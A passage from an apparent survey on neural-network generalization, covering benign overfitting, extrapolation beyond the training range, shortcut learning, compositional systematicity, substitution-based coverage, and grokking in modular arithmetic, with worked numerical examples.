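That leaves the question of noise, since an exact fit reproduces wrong labels as well as right ones. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when this is harmless for models that predict with a weighted sum of features. Suppose a few features matter and a great many vary only slightly. Each training input has its own random combination of minor features, a kind of fingerprint, and the smallest-coefficient solution uses these fingerprints to absorb the noise.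 A new input has a different fingerprint, so little of the noise affects its prediction. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

σ² × (k/n + n/R)

to the error, where σ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of examples, k the number of important directions in the data and R the effective number of unimportant ones. With 1,000 examples, 10 important directions and 100,000 equally unimportant ones, each term is 1%. With 10,000 unimportant directions, the second term rises to 10%. The unimportant directions must also have a small total variance, or they distort the part of the solution that matters.

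This gives a mechanism for Zhang and colleagues' observation that networks can fit wrong labels exactly and still do better than chance on test images. However, *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that the effect generally fails in linear regression when the true relationship does not have the form the model assumes. All of these results also concern new inputs from the training distribution, and a smooth curve that predicts well between the data points may predict poorly beyond them.

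### Most new inputs lie outside the hull

One might hope that realistic test inputs nearly always fall between the training points. In the geometric sense, almost none do. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem about points scattered evenly in a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the existing ones unless their number exceeds roughly

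2^(d/2) / d.

For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points. A small colour photograph from CIFAR10 has 3,072 dimensions.

The chance that a new image falls inside the convex hull of the training images depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, but that alone does not make this more likely. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, yet every point on it lies outside the hull of any other points on it, however close they are. Balestriero and colleagues also tested the 512 internal features of a trained image network. When they picked 10 features at random, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 features, the share was 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR10.

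The slogan is false in the hull sense, because image networks extrapolate on almost every test image and do it well. But this doesn't rule out prediction from similarity, because, as the circle shows, a new point can be outside the hull and still have a very close neighbour with the right answer.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the activity in a network's last hidden layer occupies only a few dimensions. After compressing this activity with a second network, he found most test points inside the hull. That finding depends on the compression, and Balestriero and colleagues had warned that common methods of reducing dimensions make interpolation look more common than it is. Both sides agree that being inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will answer correctly.

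### Straight lines where the target curves

Interpolation fails more predictably when an input lies far outside the training range. A ReLU unit outputs either zero or a straight line, so once an input has passed every unit's threshold, the network's output continues in a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that for very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime, the slope in any direction away from the origin approaches a constant at a rate proportional to one over the distance. In their experiments, ordinary networks of various depths and widths showed the same behaviour just outside the training data.

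Suppose a network has learned x² perfectly between −1 and 1 and keeps the slope it has at the edge. The slope of x² at 1 is 2, so at x = 3 the network gives

1 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 5,

when the correct answer is 9. At x = 10 it gives 19 instead of 100. A real ReLU network does slightly worse, because its last straight piece is flatter than the curve's slope at the edge. If ten equal pieces cover the range, the last one runs from 0.8 to 1 with a slope of 1.8, and the answer at x = 3 is about 4.6.

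A small error inside the training range does not mean the error will be small outside it. By a formula in Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), *Exactness at Inference*, the best fit with those ten pieces is never off by more than 0.005 between −1 and 1, but it is off by 4.4 at x = 3. More data from the same range does not help outside it. When Rocha and colleagues trained a small network on x² with 150 points instead of 5, its error within the range fell about eightfold, but the number of usable bends in its output rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places, and there were no data beyond the range to place any there.

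A straight continuation is correct if the target is a straight line. Xu and colleagues prove that wide ReLU networks learn such targets everywhere, given enough training data covering all directions. Networks whose units square their input, by contrast, can continue x² correctly with two layers, but not with four, because four layers produce higher powers. Kim (2025) proves in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* that even wide ReLU networks can curve near the origin if all their training data lie very far from it.

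Many modern networks also use layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such step keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however extreme the input. In their experiments, the outputs of small networks with this step levelled off soon after the inputs left the training range, whether the target was a wave, a parabola or a straight line. A level output is safer for a robot arm than one that grows without limit, but it is still wrong for a target such as x², which keeps growing outside the training range.

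### Can the data settle the continuation?

Holomorphic functions are so smooth that their values on any interval determine their values everywhere, and *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that suitable methods can extrapolate them well beyond the training range. Since x² is holomorphic, the network that outputs 5 did not use available information. However, the methods in these proofs require advance knowledge of how far out the test inputs will lie.

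Noise makes the problem harder. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares x² with the exponential 4^(x−1). The two are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. The paper proves a limit on how reliably any method can tell two such candidates apart using data from the shared range alone. If the candidates typically differ by 0.01 there and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, then with 100 examples no method can guarantee more than about a 60% chance of picking the right one, whichever it is. With 10,000 examples the limit rises above 99%. A few examples just beyond the range can help more than many inside it, because the candidates differ more there. Without them, how a learner extends the function beyond the range depends on its built-in biases.

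### Shortcuts

Networks can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on held-out data from the training distribution but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons swapped corners. It had learned to classify by location, which fit the training data just as well as classifying by shape would have.

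*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) measured a shortcut for judging whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, the answer was usually yes when the second sentence used only words from the first; 2,158 such pairs supported this pattern and 261 contradicted it. A model could therefore do well by checking for shared words, but this check wrongly accepts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".

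They tested BERT, a leading language model of the time, on sentence pairs built around this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test set.

| Type of word overlap | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same words in any order | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words from the first sentence | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause or phrase from the first sentence | 98% | 16% |

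Guessing would give 50%, so the scores in the last column are strong evidence that BERT was following the shortcuts. Its design didn't prevent it from doing better, since it scored close to 100% on every sentence type after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the same types to the training data. But when they left some types out of the additions, results on the missing types were uneven. For instance, when the additions included passives whose right answer was no but none whose right answer was yes, BERT scored zero on the missing kind, probably because it had learned to answer no to every passive. The additions had removed the broadest form of the shortcut without teaching BERT a general rule for who did what to whom.

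### When a shortcut wins

Recent theory explains why training can prefer a shortcut to a rule that fits the data better. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer ReLU network trained to output the XOR of two input bits. A third bit matches the correct answer in all but a small share of the examples. Neither XOR bit helps predict the answer on its own, but the third bit does from the start, so the weights attached to it grow exponentially fast. Once the network gets most examples right, those examples produce little loss, and learning slows before the network has learned the XOR rule. The paper proves that, as the number of input bits grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and zero on the exceptions, even with an amount of training data that would be enough to learn XOR if the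 shortcut were absent.

The proof requires the share of exceptions to approach zero as the inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when this share stays constant, the network eventually learns XOR too, without forgetting the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) finds that a strong shortcut can even help the network learn the rule. Once the examples that follow the shortcut produce little loss, the exceptions have more influence on the weights, which can be enough for capable models to learn the rule. In both accounts, the examples that follow the shortcut lose influence, and the outcome seems to depend on whether enough exceptions remain to drive further learning.

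For the simplest case, a linear model with one shortcut and one genuine feature, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives an explicit condition. The shortcut dominates if

shortcut strength × (2α − 1) > strength of the genuine feature,

where α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the answer. At 95% agreement, the shortcut needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the genuine feature. At 60%, it needs to be five times as strong.

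In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data and ask how the amount of data affects the result. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut that fails on 10% of examples. Recording which examples are exceptions to the shortcut takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the rule gives a shorter total description after roughly 2,100 examples. On this theory, more data can push a learner from a shortcut to the rule, but it can also do the reverse by making a complicated but unreliable cue worth learning. In a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted.

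### Is a rule just interpolation in the right features?

The strongest objection to separating interpolation from composition is that similarity depends on how the inputs are represented. For example, Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to predict sin x from x between −π and π, then tested it from π to 3π. They trained an identical network with the pair (sin x, cos x) as input instead of x. With this input, the training and test points lie on the same circle, so extrapolation becomes interpolation. They ran the same comparison, without changing any weights, on two pretrained models: TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series. Always answering zero would give an error of 100%.

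| Model | Error with x alone | Error with sin x and cos x supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

If a change of features can do this, perhaps every rule is interpolation in suitable features. A deep network builds its own features layer by layer, so it might then never need to do anything but interpolate.

But building those features is the computation in question, and here one of the supplied features is the answer itself. In a less extreme case from Xu and colleagues, networks failed to predict the motion of bodies under gravity for unfamiliar masses and distances, but did much better when given each pair's gravitational term, mass times displacement divided by distance cubed. The researchers had supplied the physics, and the networks only had to add up the terms. Training data alone often can't determine which features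 to build. For example, both of Aguilar and colleagues' small networks fitted the training range equally well. According to Rocha and colleagues, networks that extrapolate exactly usually do so because a person has built in the right structure.

The objection is still right that we cannot classify a network by its last step. The classification depends on whether the features the network has built remain correct on unfamiliar inputs. A network whose early layers compute the parity of any string has the rule, even if its last layer only looks up the nearest example. If those features are correct only for strings like the ones in training, the network will fail like any other interpolator.

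TimesFM shows that a person doesn't have to supply the useful features. Given only x, it continued the wave with an error of 8.9%, presumably because its pretraining included many repeating patterns. Aguilar and colleagues then gave it data from a polynomial that stays within about 1% of the wave over the training range but diverges sharply outside it. TimesFM again continued the wave, with an error of 99.8% against the polynomial.

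## Theory of composition: when known parts can be recombined

### Systematicity and the 1988 argument

Similarity is a poor guide to new combinations of familiar parts. "The girl loves John" contains the same words as "John loves the girl" but means something else. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that nothing in the design of a neural network explains why a mind that understands one of these sentences also understands the other.

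Their argument starts from systematicity, the fact that people who can understand some sentences can also understand others of related structure. They contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A traveller could memorize the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps in their grammar, though they do in their vocabulary, since someone can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

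Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that the thoughts behind the two sentences share the same parts, and that mental processes respond to how those parts fit together. In the networks they discuss, each thought has its own node, and no node determines which others exist. Such a network could have a node for "John loves the girl" but none for "the girl loves John", and it could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the reply that an engineer could always add both nodes. They answered that a theory of the mind also needs a mechanism that guarantees the pairing, and that the only known one was the "Classical" architecture, which works on structured symbols as ordinary computers do.

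If a network represents a thought only as an unordered set of features, "John, loves, the girl" fits both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John," so the network could have the right parts and combine them wrongly. Labels such as "John-as-lover" distinguish the sentences, but "John-as-lover" and "John-as-beloved" are then unrelated labels, so what the network learns about one doesn't carry over to the other.

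### Replies

*Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (Chalmers, 1990) objects that the argument would also rule out networks that imitate a conventional computer, although both sides agreed that such networks were possible and could combine parts. Chalmers traced the mistake to the example of a network with one node per thought. Most network researchers instead used distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity across many units stands for a concept, and these patterns can have internal structure. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) also points to existing attempts to build structured representations into networks.

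Chalmers also trained a network to compress 250 sentences, 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive versions, into lists of 13 numbers. He then trained a second network on 75 of the pairs to turn the list for an active sentence into the list for its passive version. It converted the remaining 50 correctly, without first unpacking them into words. This shows that a network can operate on structure in distributed form, but the test was easy. The first network had already trained on all 250 sentences, and each position had only five possible words, so the second had almost certainly met every word in every position.

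Robert Hadley later proposed a stricter standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A network is weakly systematic if it can handle new sequences of words, and strongly systematic if it can handle a word in a position the word never occupied in training, such as "Mary" as a subject when training used it only as an object. A still stronger version requires the network to get the meaning right as well as the grammar.

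Fodor and Brian McLaughlin responded to the early counterexamples by arguing that a network can learn to be systematic but can just as well learn not to be, so any success is an accident. Critics answered that the same is true of symbol systems, since a programmer can write rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". That seems right, so we can't predict much about whether a learner will be systematic from its architecture alone, and we also need to know what it learns from its training data.

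*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans that suggests how to test whether a speaker can recombine known parts. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for combining them, and another has memorized the meaning of each sentence separately. They behave identically until someone teaches them a sentence with an eleventh name. Only the speaker with the rule can then understand sentences that combine the new name with the other nine predicates.

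### Adding up the parts

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) derive how kernel machines, which predict from weighted similarity to training examples, behave on such tests. Their inputs consist of separate components, such as a colour and a shape, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For example, a red circle is equally similar to a blue circle and a red square, and less similar to a blue square.

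They prove that the output of such a machine is always a sum of values, one for each component or combination of components that the input shares with some training example. They call this *conjunction-wise additivity*. With two components, the output on a training input is

f(x) = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape).

The last term lets the machine fit any set of training answers. That term exists only for pairs seen in training, so for a new pair the machine can only add f₁ and f₂.

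Suppose there are two colours and two shapes, and the training data contain three of the four pairs. If the machine fits them without using the last term, switching from colour 1 to colour 2 changes the output by the same amount for either shape. The missing answer is therefore

f(2,1) + f(1,2) − f(1,1).

If the known answers are f(1,1) = 0, f(2,1) = 1 and f(1,2) = 1, the prediction for f(2,2) is 2. Three familiar operations fit the known answers but give different values for f(2,2).

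| Target | Three known answers | True fourth answer | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Inclusive or | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exclusive or (XOR) | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |

The data cannot determine which target is correct here, so the additive answer reflects the machine's bias. In other tasks the data do determine the answer and the machine still gets it wrong. Suppose six items belong to two hidden groups, ABC and DEF, and the task is to say whether two items belong together. From "A goes with B" and "B goes with C" a person can infer that A goes with C. If training withholds the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC, an additive machine must satisfy

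f(A,C) + f(D,F) = f(A,F) + f(D,C).

Both scores on the left should be high and both on the right should be low, which is impossible. Ordering is easier for an additive machine, because it can give each item a speed and subtract. It can then make the inference, mentioned by Fodor and Pylyshyn, that turtles are slower than Ferraris because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris.

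### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

A kernel machine can also make errors on additive targets. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the training data, usually by spreading the answer over every available feature. Part of each answer ends up in the f₁₂ term, which is missing for new pairs, so the prediction is too small. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*.

Its size depends on the salience s, the share of the machine's internal representation that encodes each single component. The remaining share, 1 − 2s, encodes the exact pair. If inputs with nothing in common have zero similarity, the prediction for the missing cell above is

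2s / (1 − 2s²).

With s = 0.5 there are no pair features and the prediction is 2, as before. With s = 0.4 the prediction falls to about 1.18. With s = 0 the machine is a lookup table that outputs zero for any pair it has not stored, which happens to be correct for XOR. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that ReLU networks with random weights approach the s = 0 case as they get deeper.

More varied training data reduce the leak. Take the task of adding two whole numbers between −4 and 4, where the machine has to learn what each symbol is worth. Training includes every pair in which at least one number belongs to a chosen set of p numbers that average zero. On all other pairs, the output is the true sum multiplied by

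m = ps / (1 + (p − 2)s).

When s = 0.4 and training includes only the pairs that contain 0, m is two thirds, so the machine outputs about 4.67 for 4 + 3 instead of 7. If training also includes the pairs that contain 1 or −1, it outputs 6.

*Shortcut bias* arises when one component predicts most of the training answers. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's example, a context signal determines whether the machine should report the category of feature A or of feature B. An additive machine can do this with values for each pairing of context and feature. But suppose training leaves out every case in which A is in category 2 and B in category 1:

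| A, B | Answer when context says A | Answer when context says B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1 (withheld) | 2 | 1 |

The rule "answer 1 in context A and 2 in context B" is right for two thirds of the training cases and wrong for every withheld case. Machines that encoded context strongly learned this shortcut, stored the exceptions as full combinations and scored zero on the withheld cases. Other machines scored 100%. The outcome depended on details such as the number of layers and the type of unit.

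Lippl and Stachenfeld found both failures in deep networks that learned their own features from pictures of digits and objects. The networks' sums for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor. In one type of network, the shortfall grew when the two digits were closer together, which made the network encode them more as a single unit. On the context task in the table, the networks did worse than chance. These tests used only tasks that an additive machine can solve, so they don't show whether deep networks, like that machine, are also unable to infer hidden groups.

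### When memorizing parts helps

The leak comes from memorizing whole combinations, but memorizing a rare part can help a learner handle new ones. Suppose the target is the total value of the items in an input, and the learner has learned that two common items are worth 7 and 2. If a single training example contains both of them and a rare item, and the total is 14, fitting that example exactly gives the rare item a value of 5, which the learner can then use in any other combination.

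*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* proves a version of this for linear models. If a test input contains t rare items, each of which appeared once in training, the expected squared error is at most about σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The proof relies on most training examples containing at most one rare item, because when rare items appear only together, the learner cannot tell how much each contributes to the total.

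The paper also tested networks that had to add up the values of three images. Some images showed handwritten characters from classes that appeared exactly once in training. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results could handle inputs with two such characters if they had memorized the training data. Networks did much worse if a strong penalty on large weights prevented memorization, or if they processed the three images as one picture. Memorization therefore helped only when networks processed the images separately.

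### Substituting parts that behaved alike

A learner can also work out from the training answers which parts are interchangeable. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, call two fragments functionally equivalent if both appear in at least k of the same contexts in the training data and swapping them never changes the answer there. The *coverage* of a dataset is the set of training inputs plus every input that can be reached from them by such swaps. According to the coverage principle, a learner that relies only on substitution can be reliable only on inputs within the coverage.

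In the three-bit parity puzzle with 111 withheld, 00 and 11 lead to the same answer, 0, when the last bit is 0. At k = 1, this one shared context is enough to make them equivalent. The learner can then replace 00 with 11 in 001, whose answer is 1, and correctly predict 1 for 111. A vote among the nearest patterns could not produce this prediction. But one shared context is weak evidence that 00 and 11 are always interchangeable. Under the rival rule "answer 1 if exactly one bit is 1", they are interchangeable before a 0 but not before a 1. In the two-by-two case, no two colours or shapes behaved alike, so the missing cell is outside the coverage and substitution gives no answer.

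Two fragments can even behave alike throughout training but differently later. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that learns to represent pedestrians as red lights because it must stop for both. This mistake becomes dangerous in an emergency vehicle, which may drive through red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

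To test the principle, Chang and colleagues trained transformers on tasks of the form

answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃),

where f₁ and f₂ were random tables, so that substitution was the main way to get new combinations right. With 50 symbols, accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance, 1 in 50. Inside it, accuracy rose with the number of contexts that supported the swap, and a single context was often not enough.

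They also prove that with n symbols, such a learner needs roughly n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) training examples to get every new combination of known steps right. For k = 2, the predicted exponent is 2.25 and the measured one was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplied the required data by about 4.8. The measured exponent was about the same for models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models would not need less data on tasks like these.

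Substitution is harder when one input affects the answer by two routes. If x₂ enters both f₁ and f₂, two fragments with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also share x₂. Chang and colleagues' models did not master this task in ordinary training, even with nearly every possible combination in the data. Very long training raised accuracy to 96%, but the network had formed a separate version of each intermediate result for each value of x₂.

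Other ways of learning can handle inputs outside the coverage. For example, a learner might discover that the order of two inputs never matters, or reuse one operation at several steps, as the rule for parity reuses XOR. Substitution handles only new combinations that the data already support, so it falls between interpolation and applying a rule.

### One pass through the network, and many

A network that has learned the right rule may still have too few layers to apply it in one pass. A transformer with 50 layers performs 50 rounds of attention for each token, no matter how long the problem is.

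Some long problems need very few rounds. For example, to find the parity of a long string, one attention layer can average the bits, and a feed-forward layer can convert the average into "odd" or "even". The difficulty is numerical precision, since for 50 bits the network must distinguish an average of 24/50 from one of 25/50.

Tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps is harder. Applying the swaps one at a time takes one step per swap. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so a network of fixed depth that uses this method fails beyond some length. Complexity theorists generally believe that no method lets a fixed-depth transformer with limited numerical precision track the cups through arbitrarily many swaps.

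Writing down intermediate steps gets around the limit. A language model runs again for each token it writes, with its earlier output as part of the input. If it writes the order of the cups after every swap, it only needs to apply one swap at a time to the last order it wrote. A longer list of swaps takes more runs of the model, with the same weights.

A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can use more tape without any change to its program. Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that a network cannot expand its memory in this way, because adding units changes its connections. A language model, however, can use the text it writes as a kind of tape, up to the maximum length of text it can process.

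Writing out the steps can also make learning easier. In Chang and colleagues' three-step task, doing so lowered the exponent for the required data from 2.58 to 1.76, because each step became a separate one-step problem. It did not fully solve the problem of inputs that act by two routes. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that small transformers applied familiar functions in new orders much more reliably when they wrote out the intermediate results.

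### How errors build up

Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. A model may join the right parts wrongly, for example by applying a swap to the wrong two cups, and every later step then starts from a wrong order. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the answer requires all k steps to be right, the chance of success is

pᵏ.

At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 10 steps correctly about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Accuracy therefore falls sharply as the number of steps grows, even though the model has learned the procedure and rarely makes an error. At 99.9% per step, it completes 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time.

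Real errors are often not independent. Suppose a model misreads 1% of problems and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, yet it completes 99% of 100-step problems. Checking also helps. If a model is right 99% of the time per step and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes before moving on, its effective accuracy per step rises to 99.9%. But the accuracy per step, p, may fall as a problem gets longer, because the later steps involve longer texts than any in training. Accuracy on the whole problem then collapses sooner than the formula predicts.

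## Training experiments: when a network switches from a table to a rule

It is hard to tell what a large language model has stored, because nobody can list everything in its training text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small network on a task whose every question and answer they know, with part of the task held out as a test. They can then repeat the training with more data, a larger network or more time. Some of these networks change from one kind of solution to another long after their training accuracy reaches 100%.

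### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, the number after 96 is 0, and 1 ÷ 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The network trained on a random half of the division table's 9,312 entries and had to fill in the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes just before 6.

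The network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out entries stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near one million. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump *grokking*.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the network needed roughly 25 to 30% of the table. In that range, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data raised the typical time to generalize by 40 to 50%, so removing five points made it five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose together, with little delay. The networks never generalized on some operations. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorized, even with 95% of the table.

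To find out what had replaced the lookup table, researchers had to look inside a network.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer adds modulo 113. The network, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, adds by rotation.

Addition modulo 7 is a smaller example of how this works. In it, 5 + 4 = 2. If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, about 51.4 degrees apart, then 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2.

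The network stores each number's coordinates on the circle, the cosine and sine of its angle, rather than the angle itself. With θ = 2π/7, the coordinates are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the coordinates using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos θ(a+b) = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb

sin θ(a+b) = sin θa · cos θb + cos θa · sin θb

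In the example these give −0.22 and 0.97, the coordinates of 2. Finally, the output weights compare this point with every candidate answer c and give each candidate the score

cos θ(a+b−c) = cos θ(a+b) · cos θc + sin θ(a+b) · sin θc.

The score is highest when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then zero or a whole number of turns.

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
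| Score for 5 + 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, too close for a confident choice. The network therefore uses several circles and adds up their scores. On circle k, consecutive numbers are k/113 of a turn apart, so the score is cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113). The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On circle 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn. On circle 35, the same answer scores −0.990. The right answer's scores on these two circles add up to 2, and the wrong answer's to about 0.01.

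Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. When they kept only the five waves in its outputs, its loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. When they removed the part of the feed-forward layer's activity that carries the waves, the network did worse than uniform guessing. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method with other sets of circles.

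The circuit still relies on some memorization. The network has to store a position on each circle for all 113 numbers, but it can then compute the answer to any of the 12,769 pairs. It has no position for a 114th symbol, so the rule generalizes only to new pairs of familiar numbers.

Networks can learn multiplication in a similar way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a transformer turns modular multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. For a network that receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, the two operations differ only in the size of the table. This explains why Power and colleagues found that subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data. However, networks don't always learn the same circuit for a task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural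 Networks* (2025) reviews work in which changes to the training settings produced different circuits for addition, and looks for a single abstract algorithm behind them.

### How the memorized answers disappear

Nanda and colleagues trained their networks with *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero unless the training examples keep it in place. In its simplest form, training then minimizes

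prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the pull.

They followed the circuit's growth by removing the five waves from the network's outputs at different points in training. This does little harm to performance on the training examples if the network relies on stored answers. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorized and the waves played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing them did more and more damage, so the circuit was taking over even for examples whose answers the network had already stored. Held-out performance did not improve during this time. It jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the stored answers, which had been interfering with the circuit's answers on new pairs.

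*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows the same process in a small network that learns the parity of three bits. The network was trained on 1,200 strings of thirty bits, in which only the first three determined the answer. The other 27 were random, but they made each string easy to recognize, so the network could use them to memorize answers. At first it had large weights on all thirty bits. Weight decay gradually shrank the weights on the irrelevant bits, and held-out accuracy jumped when the last of those weights disappeared.

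Pearce and colleagues also trained over a thousand networks on this task with different settings. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorized. More weight decay produced grokking, and still more made them generalize without a delay. With too much, they learned nothing. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise concludes that training settings explain most of the difference in how transformers and simpler networks grok, and that architecture explains little of it.

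### Why training can favour the rule

Training can replace stored answers with a rule even when the stored answers already fit the training data perfectly. Varma, Shah and colleagues argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that this happens because the rule gets the same result with smaller weights. A network's outputs are scores, and raising the score of the right answer keeps lowering the prediction loss even after every answer is correct. Higher scores require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces high scores from small weights. Grokking occurs when a network has both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly.

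Whether the table or the rule is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each stored example adds 1 to the sum of squared weights, while the rule adds 1,500 however many examples there are. With 1,000 examples the table has the smaller sum, and with 3,000 the rule does. Varma and colleagues call the point where the two are equal, here 1,500 examples, the critical dataset size. To test whether weights grow this way, they trained some networks on random labels, so that they could only memorize, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on the rule. The memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and the others did not.

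The theory also predicted behaviour that nobody had reported. If a network has learned the rule and then continues training on only a few of the same examples, the table incurs a smaller weight-decay penalty than the rule, so the network should return to the table. Varma and colleagues observed this "ungrokking". Held-out accuracy fell from 100% to near zero once the remaining dataset was small enough. The threshold size was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts, because changing the strength does not change which circuit has the smaller penalty.

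Near the critical size, a network might also learn a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size for addition modulo 113. At least six made a late jump to intermediate held-out accuracy, 83% in one case. The evidence for this effect is weaker, since the theory did not strictly require it and most runs did not show it clearly.

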